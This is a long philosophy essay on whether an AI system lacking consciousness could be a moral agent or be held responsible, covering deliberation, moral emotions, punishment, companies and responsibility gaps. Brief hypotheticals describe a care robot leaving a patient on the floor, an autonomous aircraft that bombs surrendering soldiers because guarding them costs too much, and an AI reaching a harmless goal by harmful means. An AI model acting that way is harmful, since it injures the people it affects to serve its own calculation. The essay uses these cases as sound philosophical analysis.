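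Some physicalists reply that zombies are impossible because being conscious consists in performing certain functions. If they are right, a perfect functional copy of a moral agent would be conscious too. But a machine might have all the abilities needed to act morally without performing all the functions that together make people conscious. Even these physicalists therefore have to ask which functions a moral agent needs.

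### Deliberation and unfelt belief

Himma argues for the consciousness requirement as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong.
2. Each of these capacities presupposes consciousness.
3. So a moral agent must be conscious.

Himma divides knowing right from wrong into several abilities. The agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must recognize the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at a person's head, and it must apply the principle correctly in clear cases. Himma grants that none of these conditions mentions consciousness. He supports the second premise by saying, in a passage Gudmunsen quotes, that "the very concept of deliberation presupposes the capacity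 for conscious reasoning". He also thinks praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel pride or shame, but that concerns blame, not the ability to tell right from wrong.

If "deliberation" means conscious weighing, Himma is right that a robot without consciousness can't deliberate. But the night robot still reaches a reasonable choice by comparing two calls, and Himma would have to explain why a moral agent needs conscious weighing rather than this kind of comparison. Lu counts forming rules and checking principles for consistency as real reasoning in any system that meets the functional criteria, whether or not it has experience.

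Semler's reply starts by arguing that an agent can have the kinds of mental states involved in acting for a reason without feeling them. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and she packs her passport when she travels to Zurich. There is nothing it is like for her to have this belief, and she may not think about it at all. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, but she needn't feel any longing for it. When Ambre intends to raise her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but the intention doesn't feel like anything. Semler doesn't claim that all beliefs, desires and intentions are like this, and the argument only requires that some are.

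The argument is most convincing for belief, because interpretive, representational and functionalist accounts of belief don't require any feeling. It is less convincing for desire, since some theories connect desire with pleasure. Semler objects that satisfying a desire causes pleasure, and a cause is distinct from its effect. But a theory can say that wanting something is being disposed to feel pleasure at getting it. A glass's fragility is distinct from its shattering, yet nothing is fragile if it can't shatter. Similarly, on this theory, nothing could have desires if it couldn't feel pleasure. Semler therefore has to argue that this theory of desire is wrong, as many philosophers think it is.

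A defender of the requirement can also point out that Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious people. John Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Kaitlyn's belief meets this condition because she can call it to mind, but no state of a zombie would meet it. Semler's examples are consistent with Searle's principle, so they can't refute it. Still, Kaitlyn's state already leads her to pack her passport, and it is hard to see why it must also be able to become conscious to count as a belief.

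### Seeing red and grasping wrong

Raffaele Rodogno argues in *Robots and the limits of morality* (2016), as Semler reports, that a moral agent must have the concept of moral wrongness. Rodogno thinks that to have this concept fully, one must have learned to judge well when certain emotions, such as guilt or indignation, are appropriate, and that nobody can learn this without feeling such emotions. If he is right, a being that feels nothing can't grasp what "wrong" means.

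Rodogno compares the concept of wrongness with the concept of red. A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches could sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones and draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she couldn't grasp why some colours calm people or tire them, because these effects depend on how the colours look. In the same way, an agent without moral emotions would miss part of what it is for an act to be wrong.

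Semler replies that this would at most show that the woman's concept of red is incomplete. Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary supports this reply. Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but they generally assume that she already had the concept. Semler also thinks the blind woman could learn that blue calms people and study what happens in their brains. The woman might even work out that red could make people angry because they associate it with blood and fire.

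The concept of pain poses a similar problem. People have a first-person concept of pain, from having felt it, and a third-person concept, which they use when somebody else is hurt. An agent with only the third-person concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. She adds that many concepts with moral uses, such as equality, have no special feeling attached, and that someone can know what a promise is without having had one broken.

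Rodogno could answer that guilt is more closely tied to wrongness than calm is to blue. Blue would still be blue if it made everyone anxious, but perhaps part of what we mean by calling an act wrong is that the person who did it should feel guilty. Even so, the third step of his argument needs support. A woman who has never been jealous may judge very well when her friends' jealousy is reasonable. She has felt other emotions, which may help her, so her case casts doubt on the third step without refuting it.

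Semler also appeals to the zombie, which would use the word "wrong" exactly as people do. This doesn't settle the matter, because Rodogno could say that the zombie uses the word correctly without fully grasping it. Anyone who takes that view has to say what the zombie fails to grasp, and by definition nothing the zombie says or does would reveal the failure.

### Feeling the pull of a reason

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms are much like zombies, because they make decisions that matter morally and feel nothing. Her central argument runs roughly as follows:

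1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for an agent only if it matters to the agent.
3. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel.
4. So a being that can't feel isn't a moral agent.

Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's groceries whenever it sees her struggling. Véliz thinks the woman's struggle is only an instruction for the robot, not a reason. The robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like, so it can't want to relieve them. If you tell a zombie that it is hurting you by standing on your foot, and it steps off, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave. For a machine without feelings, values would be items on a list, each perhaps with a numerical weight.

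Véliz also thinks that a machine without sentience won't behave adequately when faced with ethical problems, because it can only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, a programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, and then have to add an exception for vaccinating children. This is a fair criticism of software that follows a list of rules, but current language models don't work that way, and they can generally tell a vaccination from an assault.

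She also complains that you can't persuade an algorithm to change its goal. Her example is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software can't decide that preying on these people is wrong and stop. But giving it a capacity for pain wouldn't by itself enable it to question its goal, so its inflexibility isn't evidence about what sentience contributes.

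Semler answers Véliz by going through the three abilities she includes in responding to moral reasons. An agent could notice that someone is in pain from the neural signs of pain, or because somebody said so. It could then treat the pain as a reason against an act and change its decision. People often feel drawn towards the right choice, but Semler thinks this feeling isn't necessary. If we found out that a woman had made a long series of sensible, flexible moral decisions without any feelings influencing them, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also lead people to act wrongly. Ronald Arkin has suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't experience fear or frustration.

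Whether Véliz's argument succeeds depends on what it means for something to matter to an agent. If it means that the agent has feelings about the thing, her third premise is true, but her second is doubtful. A nurse at the end of a long shift may feel nothing when Mr Lee rings his bell and still go to him because he needs help. If it means that the agent gives the thing the right place in its decisions, for example by looking out for it and giving up other things for its sake, the second premise is plausible. But then Véliz needs another argument to show that a being without feelings couldn't do this. She can say that the exhausted nurse cares about Mr Lee only because she has had feelings at other times. That may be true of nurses, but it is a claim about how people come to care, and it doesn't show that a being without feelings couldn't care in this sense.

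Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue in *When robots should do the wrong thing* (2017) that robots can't make moral decisions or act for reasons because they aren't conscious. On Semler's reading, they assume that acting for reasons requires consciousness, and she objects that they don't explain why. In an earlier paper, Jenkins and Purves said robots would plausibly lack capacities, such as empathy, that humans need to make moral decisions. But other kinds of agents may not need them. Purves and Jenkins had also argued, with Bradley Strawser, that nobody can write morality down as rules. Semler replies that this would be a problem with how people program machines, and that an agent without consciousness needn't follow written rules.

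### Motivation without feeling

Véliz bases her account of motivation on David Hume, who held that beliefs alone don't move us to act morally and that we need passions as well. A robot could believe that Mr Lee was in pain and still stay in its charging station. Semler can agree, because she thinks the robot would need a desire too. But on what philosophers now call the Humean account, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and it needn't involve any particular feeling. So Véliz and Semler can both claim to follow Hume, but they disagree about whether a passion must be felt.

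Semler also points out that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, whose hedonistic version says that people do everything to maximise their own pleasure. People sometimes help others because it is right, or for the other person's sake, and Kant thought that moral action shouldn't depend on feelings at all. This shows that a good feeling needn't be the agent's goal, but Véliz doesn't say that it is. On her view, when we imagine hurting someone, we remember what pain is like, and this memory makes us hold back. The memory could move a person who wasn't hoping to feel better.

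Véliz is probably right about how most people come to care about others, and Semler accepts that morality might be harder for people who felt less. But a machine could come to care about others in a different way. If a robot reliably gives up other goals to help the residents, looks for ways to help that nobody has mentioned and keeps trying when its first attempt fails, we have good evidence that it wants them to be well. Semler suggests that a being without feelings might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying the selfish ones.

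### How much experience does understanding take?

Hills describes moral understanding as a set of six abilities and does not mention feeling in any of them. Sliwa gives experience a larger role. She thinks it helps people see what makes an act wrong, but according to Semler she allows that there are other ways to see it. Many people will still feel that a being that has never suffered can't really understand why it was bad to leave Mr Lee on the floor.

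Semler tries to weaken this intuition with examples of people who understand something they haven't experienced. A man can understand that being a refugee matters morally without having been one. Someone can know what disloyalty is, and avoid it, before a friend has ever betrayed them. We understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we can't imagine what being an octopus is like. A similar experience can also mislead. If someone claimed to understand depression because they had been sad, a friend with depression could fairly object.

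Véliz can accept all of this. On her view, it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, so someone who has never given birth can still empathise with a woman in labour. Everyone in Semler's examples has that sense. Even our concern for the octopus may depend on knowing that pain hurts. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative, because there are no known beings with moral understanding but no consciousness.

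She replies that defenders of this view must explain two things. The first is why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough if you have never felt it. A defender might say that pain is bad because of how it feels, so someone who has never felt it knows that it is bad but not why. Such a person would be like Omar with his rulebook. But Omar can't apply what he knows to a new case, whereas a robot that had never felt pain could explain that pain makes people desperate for it to stop. It could also judge how bad a pain was by what people would give up to escape it, and use this to decide whom to help first.

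A second question is why having felt pain should help someone understand morality more broadly. If Omar secretly read Mrs Hall's letters and she never found out, he would wrong her without causing her any pain. Knowing what a burn feels like doesn't obviously help anyone see that this is wrong. So the view that understanding requires some experience is most plausible for cruelty and neglect, and least plausible for wrongs such as cheating and prying. A being that felt nothing might have a shallower understanding of some wrongs and an ordinary understanding of others, as many people do.

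### Is it the real thing?

Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action. She considers the objection that she has weakened the idea of a moral agent, since a critic might say that only conscious intentional acts have a genuine source. She replies that the critic would have to explain what is special about these acts, and might end up discounting everything people do without conscious thought. The second part of this reply isn't convincing, because a critic can require the agent to be conscious without requiring each act to be, a distinction Semler herself draws at the start. But the critic still has to explain what the agent's consciousness adds.

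Semler asks us to imagine a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. She doesn't see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible, whereas Véliz thinks the idea of a zombie moral agent is incoherent. Gudmunsen points out that such intuitions may simply reflect the theory a person already holds. Someone who believes fire requires a substance called phlogiston will feel sure that a fireplace without phlogiston can't contain a fire, but that certainty isn't evidence for phlogiston. The same warning applies to readers who find Semler's zombie obviously responsible.

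Someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can still count companies as moral agents, even if companies themselves don't seem conscious. As Semler notes, conscious people make up a company, so one can say that they supply whatever consciousness moral agency requires.

Semler accepts that her argument won't persuade people who think responsibility depends on emotions, as P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker do. She offers two readings of her conclusion. On the stronger reading, the engineers' robot would be a moral agent. On the weaker one, defenders of the requirement now have to say which ability a being without consciousness must lack. Her arguments support the weaker reading better, because several of her examples show only that conscious people can do without a particular feeling.

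Even if such a robot were a moral agent, it shouldn't necessarily do everything human moral agents do. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler argues that we have grounds for reserving certain decisions for humans, because artificial agents without consciousness would differ from us in their moral status and feelings.

### Psychopathy and autism

Nobody can study a zombie, so philosophers have looked at people who seem to differ from others in empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what another person feels. Affective empathy is feeling some of it too, and only this kind clearly requires consciousness.

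Semler describes two arguments that draw on these cases. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that moral agency doesn't require empathy, because autistic people lack it but can deliberate and make moral judgements. Elisa Aaltola argued in 2014 that moral agency requires affective empathy. On her account, psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but don't share the feeling, while autistic people share the feeling but are poor at working out what others feel. If autistic people are moral agents and psychopaths aren't, affective empathy might explain the difference. Kennett and Aaltola therefore describe autism differently, unless Kennett means only cognitive empathy.

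Aaltola's argument also assumes that psychopaths aren't moral agents. Semler replies that they may simply be bad ones. Citing Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, she suggests that psychopaths might understand moral concepts but choose to ignore them or lack the motivation to act on them. Even if psychopaths aren't moral agents, a lack of affective empathy may not be the reason, since they also have wide-ranging difficulties governing themselves rationally.

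Véliz thinks psychopaths can report what other people consider wrong but have no moral convictions of their own. She cites research in which psychopaths who tolerated more pain tended to be more callous, and suggests that moral emotions may require some minimum sensitivity to pain. But this correlation doesn't show that insensitivity to pain causes callousness, and findings about people who feel less pain than average may have little bearing on a being that feels none.

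This is weak evidence for any conclusion about machines. Both groups are varied, and they differ from other people in more than empathy. To test whether affective empathy is necessary, we would want someone who lacked it completely but was otherwise like everyone else, and Semler says no such being exists. Most importantly, psychopaths and autistic people are conscious, so their cases wouldn't show that a moral agent can lack consciousness, even if they showed that empathy is unnecessary. They might support the consciousness requirement, though, by showing that a moral agent needs a certain kind of feeling.

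### If we can't tell who is conscious

Another argument against the requirement starts from our ignorance. It extends Tollon's point that we can't verify inner states even in other people. Gudmunsen sets out a version about consciousness:

1. Humans don't know whether other agents are conscious.
2. If they don't know this, their judgements about who is a moral agent can't depend on who is conscious.
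3. If those judgements can't depend on it, consciousness isn't a condition of moral agency.
4. So consciousness isn't a condition of moral agency.

Gudmunsen thinks the first premise is false, because we have good reason to believe that other people are conscious. They resemble us in every way that seems relevant, and a world in which only one person had experiences would be strange. So Gudmunsen limits the argument to non-humans. Experts disagree about whether fish feel pain, and consciousness in machines is even harder to judge. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that different theories use different markers of consciousness, and that it is doubtful whether we can use those markers for AI at all.

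The main reply is that consciousness may be necessary for moral agency even if it is a poor test for it. If a man fell from a cliff in 1340 and nobody can ever find out whether someone pushed him, it is still true that he was murdered only if someone killed him. Himma argues similarly that if moral agency requires consciousness and we can't tell whether a machine is conscious, then we can't justifiably call the machine a moral agent, but consciousness is still required.

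Gudmunsen answers with a thought experiment about water. On an imaginary planet, half of what people call water is H2O and half is a different substance, XYZ, and nobody there can tell them apart. It would be odd to say that these people are wrong half the time, because their word "water" covers both. Similarly, Gudmunsen argues, our concept of a moral agent can't depend on a difference we can't detect. But the people on this planet don't know there are two substances, whereas we have the concept of consciousness and each of us knows at least one example of it. We can therefore intend a condition for moral agency to include consciousness even where we can't check for it.

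Gudmunsen also objects that a condition we can verify only in humans unfairly favours humans. It would be unfair to assume that every non-human fails it. But the condition is the same for everyone, and only our knowledge of who meets it differs. The argument from ignorance therefore gives us a reason not to rely on consciousness when we decide how to treat a machine, but it doesn't show that a moral agent could lack consciousness.

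The argument would be stronger if there were no fact about whether some animals or machines are conscious. David Papineau and Peter Carruthers think this may be so for many animals. In humans, certain functions and certain kinds of brain activity occur together, and the word "conscious" fits both equally well. An animal or a machine might have the functions without the brain activity. On their view, there would then be no fact about whether it was conscious, so it would neither meet the requirement nor fail it. This view depends on disputed claims about consciousness, and even if it is right, a condition can be necessary and still have borderline cases. A night guard must be awake to keep watch, although someone nodding off is neither clearly awake nor clearly asleep.

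Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, who cite Semler's article in support of their approach, respond to the disagreement politically. They start from John Rawls's idea that citizens count as persons because they have two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for forming and pursuing a conception of a good life. The first includes understanding principles of justice, applying them and wanting to act on them. Rawls wanted an account of persons that people with very different philosophies could share, so it can't depend on a controversial theory that every desire involves feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that this argument isn't enough, since Rawls may have assumed without saying so that persons are sentient. They examine each capacity and conclude that neither requires sentience, though they don't think any current AI system has both. Someone who agreed with them could accept a machine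 as a fellow citizen and still doubt, as a matter of philosophy, that it really wanted to be just.

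## Acting wrongly and being blameworthy

Mr Lee's daughter might say that the night robot did wrong when it left her father on the floor. She might also blame it. With an ordinary adult, the two usually go together, because we blame a carer who does wrong without an excuse. Semler thinks wrongdoing and blameworthiness can occur separately, and that "moral agent" therefore covers two statuses.

- A deontic moral agent can do things that are morally right or wrong. It must be able to act intentionally and must have moral concepts. ("Deontic" means having to do with duty.)
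- A responsible moral agent can also be blameworthy for the wrong it does. In addition to the abilities of a deontic agent, it must respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

Every responsible agent is also a deontic agent, since an agent can be blameworthy for a wrong only if it can do wrong. Philosophers have long held that blame also requires that the agent controlled the act and knew what it was and why it mattered. The extra abilities that a responsible agent needs correspond to these two conditions. Semler treats responsiveness to moral reasons as the ability needed for control, and moral understanding as part of what is needed for knowledge.

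### Lennie, Suzie and Huck

Lennie, in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment and kills animals, and eventually a woman, without meaning to. Afterwards, he has some idea that he has done something bad. Semler, who takes the example from Michael McKenna, thinks that Lennie acts wrongly but isn't responsible for it. The example is slightly awkward, because when an ordinary adult kills someone by accident, we want to know whether he was careless before we say that he did wrong.

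Suzie, a girl who punches a classmate, is a clearer case. Even if she means to hit him and knows that hitting is wrong, we don't hold her to account as we would an adult. Psychopaths would be like Suzie if they know which acts are wrong but can't see this as a reason to hold back, though the evidence about them is mixed. A lion that kills a gazelle is a different case, because a lion can't understand that an act is wrong.

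Semler also applies the distinction to Huckleberry Finn. Huck responds to a moral reason when he helps Jim, but she thinks his understanding is too undeveloped for him to deserve praise. That is a harsh verdict on someone who takes a serious risk to protect another person. She may not need to deny him praise, because some philosophers question the assumption that praise and blame require the same capacities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. If they require different capacities, Huck could deserve credit for helping Jim before he is mature enough for full blame.

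### Only a smaller share of responsibility?

Semler thinks that responsibility comes in degrees and that the boundaries are vague, but that whether an agent's acts are open to moral judgement at all is a yes-or-no matter. An act can be partly right, but it makes no sense to call someone partly the kind of being whose acts can be right. Her view differs from one on which Suzie is a little responsible and will become more so as she grows up, with no need for a second status.

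Children acquire moral concepts gradually, so at some age it will be unclear whether a child's acts can be wrong. But Semler doesn't need a sharp line. Water can be warm enough for a bath and too cool for tea, and both descriptions are useful even though they belong to one scale.

She also argues from the case of Kanav, who steals a colleague's dog because someone forces him to. She thinks the theft is still wrong, but Kanav isn't to blame for it. If single acts can be wrong without being blameworthy, there could also be agents who are never to blame for the wrong they do.

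The step from acts to agents needs more support. P. F. Strawson distinguished two kinds of reason for not resenting someone who has hurt you. Learning that somebody pushed him excuses him this time but leaves him open to blame for what he does later. Learning that he is three years old exempts him from that kind of blame altogether. Kanav has an excuse, but Suzie would need something closer to an exemption. An opponent can therefore say that only agents capable of responsibility can do wrong, and that Kanav is one of them.

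Semler finds it implausible that doing wrong should require a more advanced ability that the wrongdoer isn't using. But some requirements work like this. For example, a five-year-old can't sign a binding contract, even one that nobody would try to enforce. Kanav's case doesn't settle whether doing wrong requires such an ability, so the answer depends on what we should say about Suzie.

### Do we mean it when we say that a child did wrong?

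We also say that a computer is doing the wrong thing when it malfunctions, and nobody takes this for moral criticism. Perhaps we call Suzie's punch wrong only to teach her not to hit people. Semler replies that we also tell each other it was wrong when Suzie isn't there to learn. We also say that psychopaths act wrongly when we don't expect them to improve.

The way we talk can't settle this, however. Haksar observed that we tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, but Semler denies that toddlers who can't yet apply moral words are moral agents of either kind. Asking what the victim can complain about is more helpful. The boy Suzie punched has a grievance against her, and she owes him an apology even if it would be unfair to punish her as an adult. If a dog had bitten him, his grievance would be against its owner. So there seems to be a stage at which someone can owe things to others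 before she is fully open to blame.

Semler's own reasoning raises a different problem. She requires moral concepts because it would be unfair to hold an agent to standards it couldn't understand. It seems just as unfair to hold an agent to standards it can't act on, yet she doesn't require a deontic agent to respond to moral reasons. Her best answer is probably that an agent can meet a moral standard for nonmoral reasons. A psychopath who sees no moral reason not to hit people can still refrain to stay out of prison. An agent that couldn't refrain for any reason would be a poor candidate for either status.

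### What accountability involves

Suppose a carer called Priya forgets to give Mr Lee his evening tablets because she is watching football. Gary Watson distinguished two things we might mean by calling someone responsible. The lapse is attributable to Priya if it reflects what she cares about, and that evening she cared more about football than about Mr Lee. She is accountable for it if others may fairly demand better of her and blame her for falling short. David Shoemaker adds answerability, which means we can properly ask for her reasons.

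Semler uses "responsible agents" to mean accountable ones, but she allows that the weaker kinds of responsibility might apply to merely deontic agents. For example, the night robot's decision could reflect what it cares about, and the robot could give its reasons, even if it were doubtful whether Mr Lee's daughter should resent it.

Strawson called resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt "reactive attitudes", meaning responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. He contrasted them with an objective attitude, in which we treat someone as a problem to manage. You would resent a colleague for reading your letters, but if he did it while delirious, you would call a doctor instead. Resenting someone involves demanding better treatment from them, so resentment seems out of place towards something that could never understand the demand.

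The demand also calls for a reply. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter on answerability, argues that we must consider a person's capacities both when he acted and when we hold him responsible, and that we must be ready to listen to his answer. A man who develops dementia after committing a crime may have been fully responsible when he acted but be unable to answer for it now. An overnight update could likewise leave the night robot unable to answer for what it did, even if it was responsible when it acted.

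Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, treats accountability as a position within a human practice, which no ability can secure by itself. Whoever holds this position can be challenged and sanctioned, and has to bear the consequences. Fenoglio thinks that language models don't hold it, however capable they become, but leaves open whether future institutions could give it to artificial systems. This view explains why a robot that nobody ever questions isn't accountable to anyone. But the practice can't make just anything accountable. Medieval courts put pigs on trial, and this didn't make the pigs accountable, so abilities must matter too.

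A responsible agent doesn't have to behave perfectly. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, points out that we can hold someone accountable for breaking a norm only if they broke it. But others must be able to bring the agent to see the error, and the agent must respond appropriately. Fleig-Goldstein thinks this requires a commitment to the norm, and proposes to measure commitments by making the norm harder to keep. A vegan who eats meat only when starving on a desert island is more committed than one who eats it when there is nothing else on the menu.

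Two people on the island might eat meat, one believing that it is wrong and the other that veganism allows exceptions for survival. A drug that gave them more grit might stop the first, but it wouldn't affect the second. A dog that leaves food alone only while its owner is watching has at most a very weak commitment to leaving it alone. Its guilty look isn't evidence of a stronger commitment, because dogs give the same look when they have done nothing wrong but expect a scolding.

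This test is useful because we can apply it to a machine without first finding beliefs inside it. But an agent can persist in pursuing something without accepting a norm. A heroin addict may find ever more ingenious ways to get the drug as his money runs out, without thinking that he ought to take it. We would also want to see whether an agent treats its failures as faults, for example by trying to make amends to the people it has let down.

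### Punishing something that can't suffer

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows that they are surrendering, but perhaps it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. We would charge a human pilot with a war crime. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the buyers of the risk and couldn't predict what a learning system would choose. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who sent the aircraft but didn't choose the target. That leaves the aircraft, and his argument against blaming it runs roughly as follows:

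1. Something can be morally responsible only if we could, at least in principle, punish or reward it.
2. To punish something, we must make it suffer.
3. No machine in the foreseeable future will be able to suffer.
4. So no machine in the foreseeable future will be morally responsible.

Sparrow grants that we could dock a machine's wages, lock it up or destroy it. He doesn't count any of these as punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that could move us to pity, and to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls the resulting argument against military robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

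Whether punishment requires suffering depends on what punishment is for. If its purpose is to give wrongdoers the pain they deserve, it does. But a court that takes away a reckless driver's licence condemns what he did, protects other people and discourages him from doing it again. It could do all this even if he didn't suffer, as long as he wanted to drive. A machine with desires could lose something it wanted in the same way.

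The first premise is doubtful too. Semler distinguishes being responsible from being held responsible. Whether someone is to blame depends on what she did and what she was capable of at the time, not on what penalties we can impose afterwards. Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers supports Semler. Children can suffer, but he thinks they aren't fit for punishment because they don't understand the full moral significance of what they do. An unfeeling machine might have that understanding.

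Semler draws the strange conclusion that, since nothing could harm such a machine's welfare, we could punish it in whatever way worked best, even in advance or for something it hadn't done. But if it makes no difference whether the robot did the deed, we are adjusting it rather than holding it responsible, as an engineer might reset every lift in a building after a fault in one.

If machines could suffer, armies would have less reason to want them. Sparrow points out that we would have to care about their deaths as we do about soldiers' deaths, so using them wouldn't spare anyone. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, similarly argues that machines unlike us couldn't answer for killing, and that it would be cruel to create machines like us just to fight. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of killer robots and deny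 that responsibility is the crucial moral question about them.

### Companies as a second standard

We hold companies responsible as well as people. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been sloppy from top to bottom, yet nobody bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to call for. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, takes this case from Philip Pettit and argues that the company itself could have borne responsibility. Adapting conditions that he and Pettit had proposed for groups, he suggests that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it has

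- moral agency: it can judge whether its options are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements;
- knowledge: it has the information it needs to make these judgements, or can reasonably get it;
- control: it can choose between its options.

A company's decisions need not be its members' decisions added together. Suppose a ferry company lets a ship sail only if the doors, the crew and the weather are all fit, and three managers vote on each point. Anna doubts the doors, Bill doubts the crew and Cara doubts the weather, but each is satisfied about the other two points. Every point passes by two votes to one, so the ship sails, although all three managers think it should stay in port. List cites formal results showing that a group can hold a view that none of its members shares.

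He concludes that members are responsible for what a company does only if they played a relevant part, by carrying out the act, authorising it or designing the organisation. Anna, Bill and Cara each played a part and could have spoken up. But their shares of the blame may add up to less than we would assign to one person who had knowingly sent out an unsafe ship.

List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet the same conditions, and Laukyte's *Artificial agents among us* (2017) applies them to artificial agents. List suggests that companies are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments. We can challenge their decisions with moral reasons and expect an answer, which makes them what Pettit calls "conversable". Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä also compare robots with groups, but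 deny that either is morally responsible.

An obvious objection is that a company can respond to moral reasons only because conscious people work there. When a ferry company considers whether passengers might drown, somebody in it has to understand what drowning is. List replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, by whatever mechanism, and that an AI system would need a different one. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks responsible agents must have human parts. But no company has ever made a moral judgement without conscious people, so companies can't show that something with no conscious parts could make one. They are better evidence that a responsible agent doesn't need a single brain or feelings of its own.

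Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that companies can even have a form of guilt. A company can accept that it was at fault, concentrate on what went wrong, compensate its victims and change its ways. Semler agrees that this serves much of the purpose of guilt, but thinks that after an oil spill we also want someone to feel bad about it. A director might feel ashamed on the company's behalf, but a machine without consciousness has nobody inside it who could feel shame.

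### Wrongs for which nobody is to blame

List adapts Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. A gap arises when an entity that can act but isn't responsible does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, though a normal human would have been responsible for doing it. Semler uses a similar definition but thinks a genuine gap also requires the act to be wrong. If a bank puts a giraffe in charge of security and the giraffe takes the money, the manager has done wrong but the giraffe hasn't, so there is no gap. If a government puts a child in charge of welfare payments and she distributes them unfairly, she does wrong. There is a gap because the officials are to blame for appointing her, but nobody is to blame for the unfair payments.

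This means that improving a machine can create a gap in responsibility. While the machine is only a tool, the people who make or use it are responsible for any wrong. If the machine becomes able to do wrong before it can answer for what it does, it will be in the child's position. Sparrow expects machines to reach this stage and finds it hard to imagine them getting past it.

Philosophers disagree about how wide the gap would be. Andreas Matthias argues that manufacturers can't be responsible for learning machines whose behaviour they can't predict. List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses them, and he seems right. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is plainly to blame. Still, a machine might cause harm even though everyone involved had taken proper care.

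A responsibility gap doesn't justify blaming something that isn't responsible. As List points out, a hurricane doesn't become responsible for damage just because we can't find anyone else to blame. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take over the responsibility. Failing that, the law could make owners pay for any harm their systems cause, whether or not the owners were at fault. This would compensate Mr Lee's daughter and discourage companies from using algorithms to avoid responsibility. She might still have nobody to blame, as happens after many accidents.

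### Which roles suit an unfeeling moral agent?

Semler wouldn't give an unfeeling robot every job, even if it were fully responsible for its acts. She assumes that only conscious beings are moral patients, so we couldn't wrong the robot even though it could wrong us. It would know that betrayal hurts, but it could never feel betrayed or feel guilty about betraying someone.

None of this matters much in a mechanic. If a customer asks to jump the queue because her cat is ill, she needs the mechanic to weigh her request fairly against the other customers' claims. These things matter more in a commander who decides whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks the soldier needs a commander who shares a bond with the unit and will feel the weight of the decision. Jurors should be the defendant's equals in the moral community and people who could one day stand trial themselves.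 A doctor without feelings might be fine for a single screening but less suitable for years of treatment.

These comparisons assume that the human and the robot are equally competent. If the robot commander lost far fewer soldiers, that could outweigh its lack of feeling, as in Danaher's example of choosing between a soldier and a more accurate weapon. The case for human jurors depends less on equal competence, because a jury exists partly so that people answer to their equals.

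### Whom people actually blame

A meta-analysis of psychological experiments in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (Noh, 2025) found that people treat some existing AI systems as moral agents even when they don't think the systems are conscious or have free will. People also spread responsibility among users, programmers and manufacturers, including those whose contributions they don't consider wrongful.

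*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which people rated the moral responsibility of AI systems above the midpoint of the scale. On average, they held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans. This supports John Danaher's suggestion that people will want to punish someone for harm that robots do, even when philosophers can find no suitable target.

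When people assign blame, what an agent did seems to matter more than whether it is a machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham found in *Who's to Blame?* that people blamed agents who broke norms more than agents who followed them, by a similar margin for humans and machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a 50-participant experiment in which people blamed an AI more than its user when the user gave it a harmless goal and it pursued that goal by harmful means. But *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, though they often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

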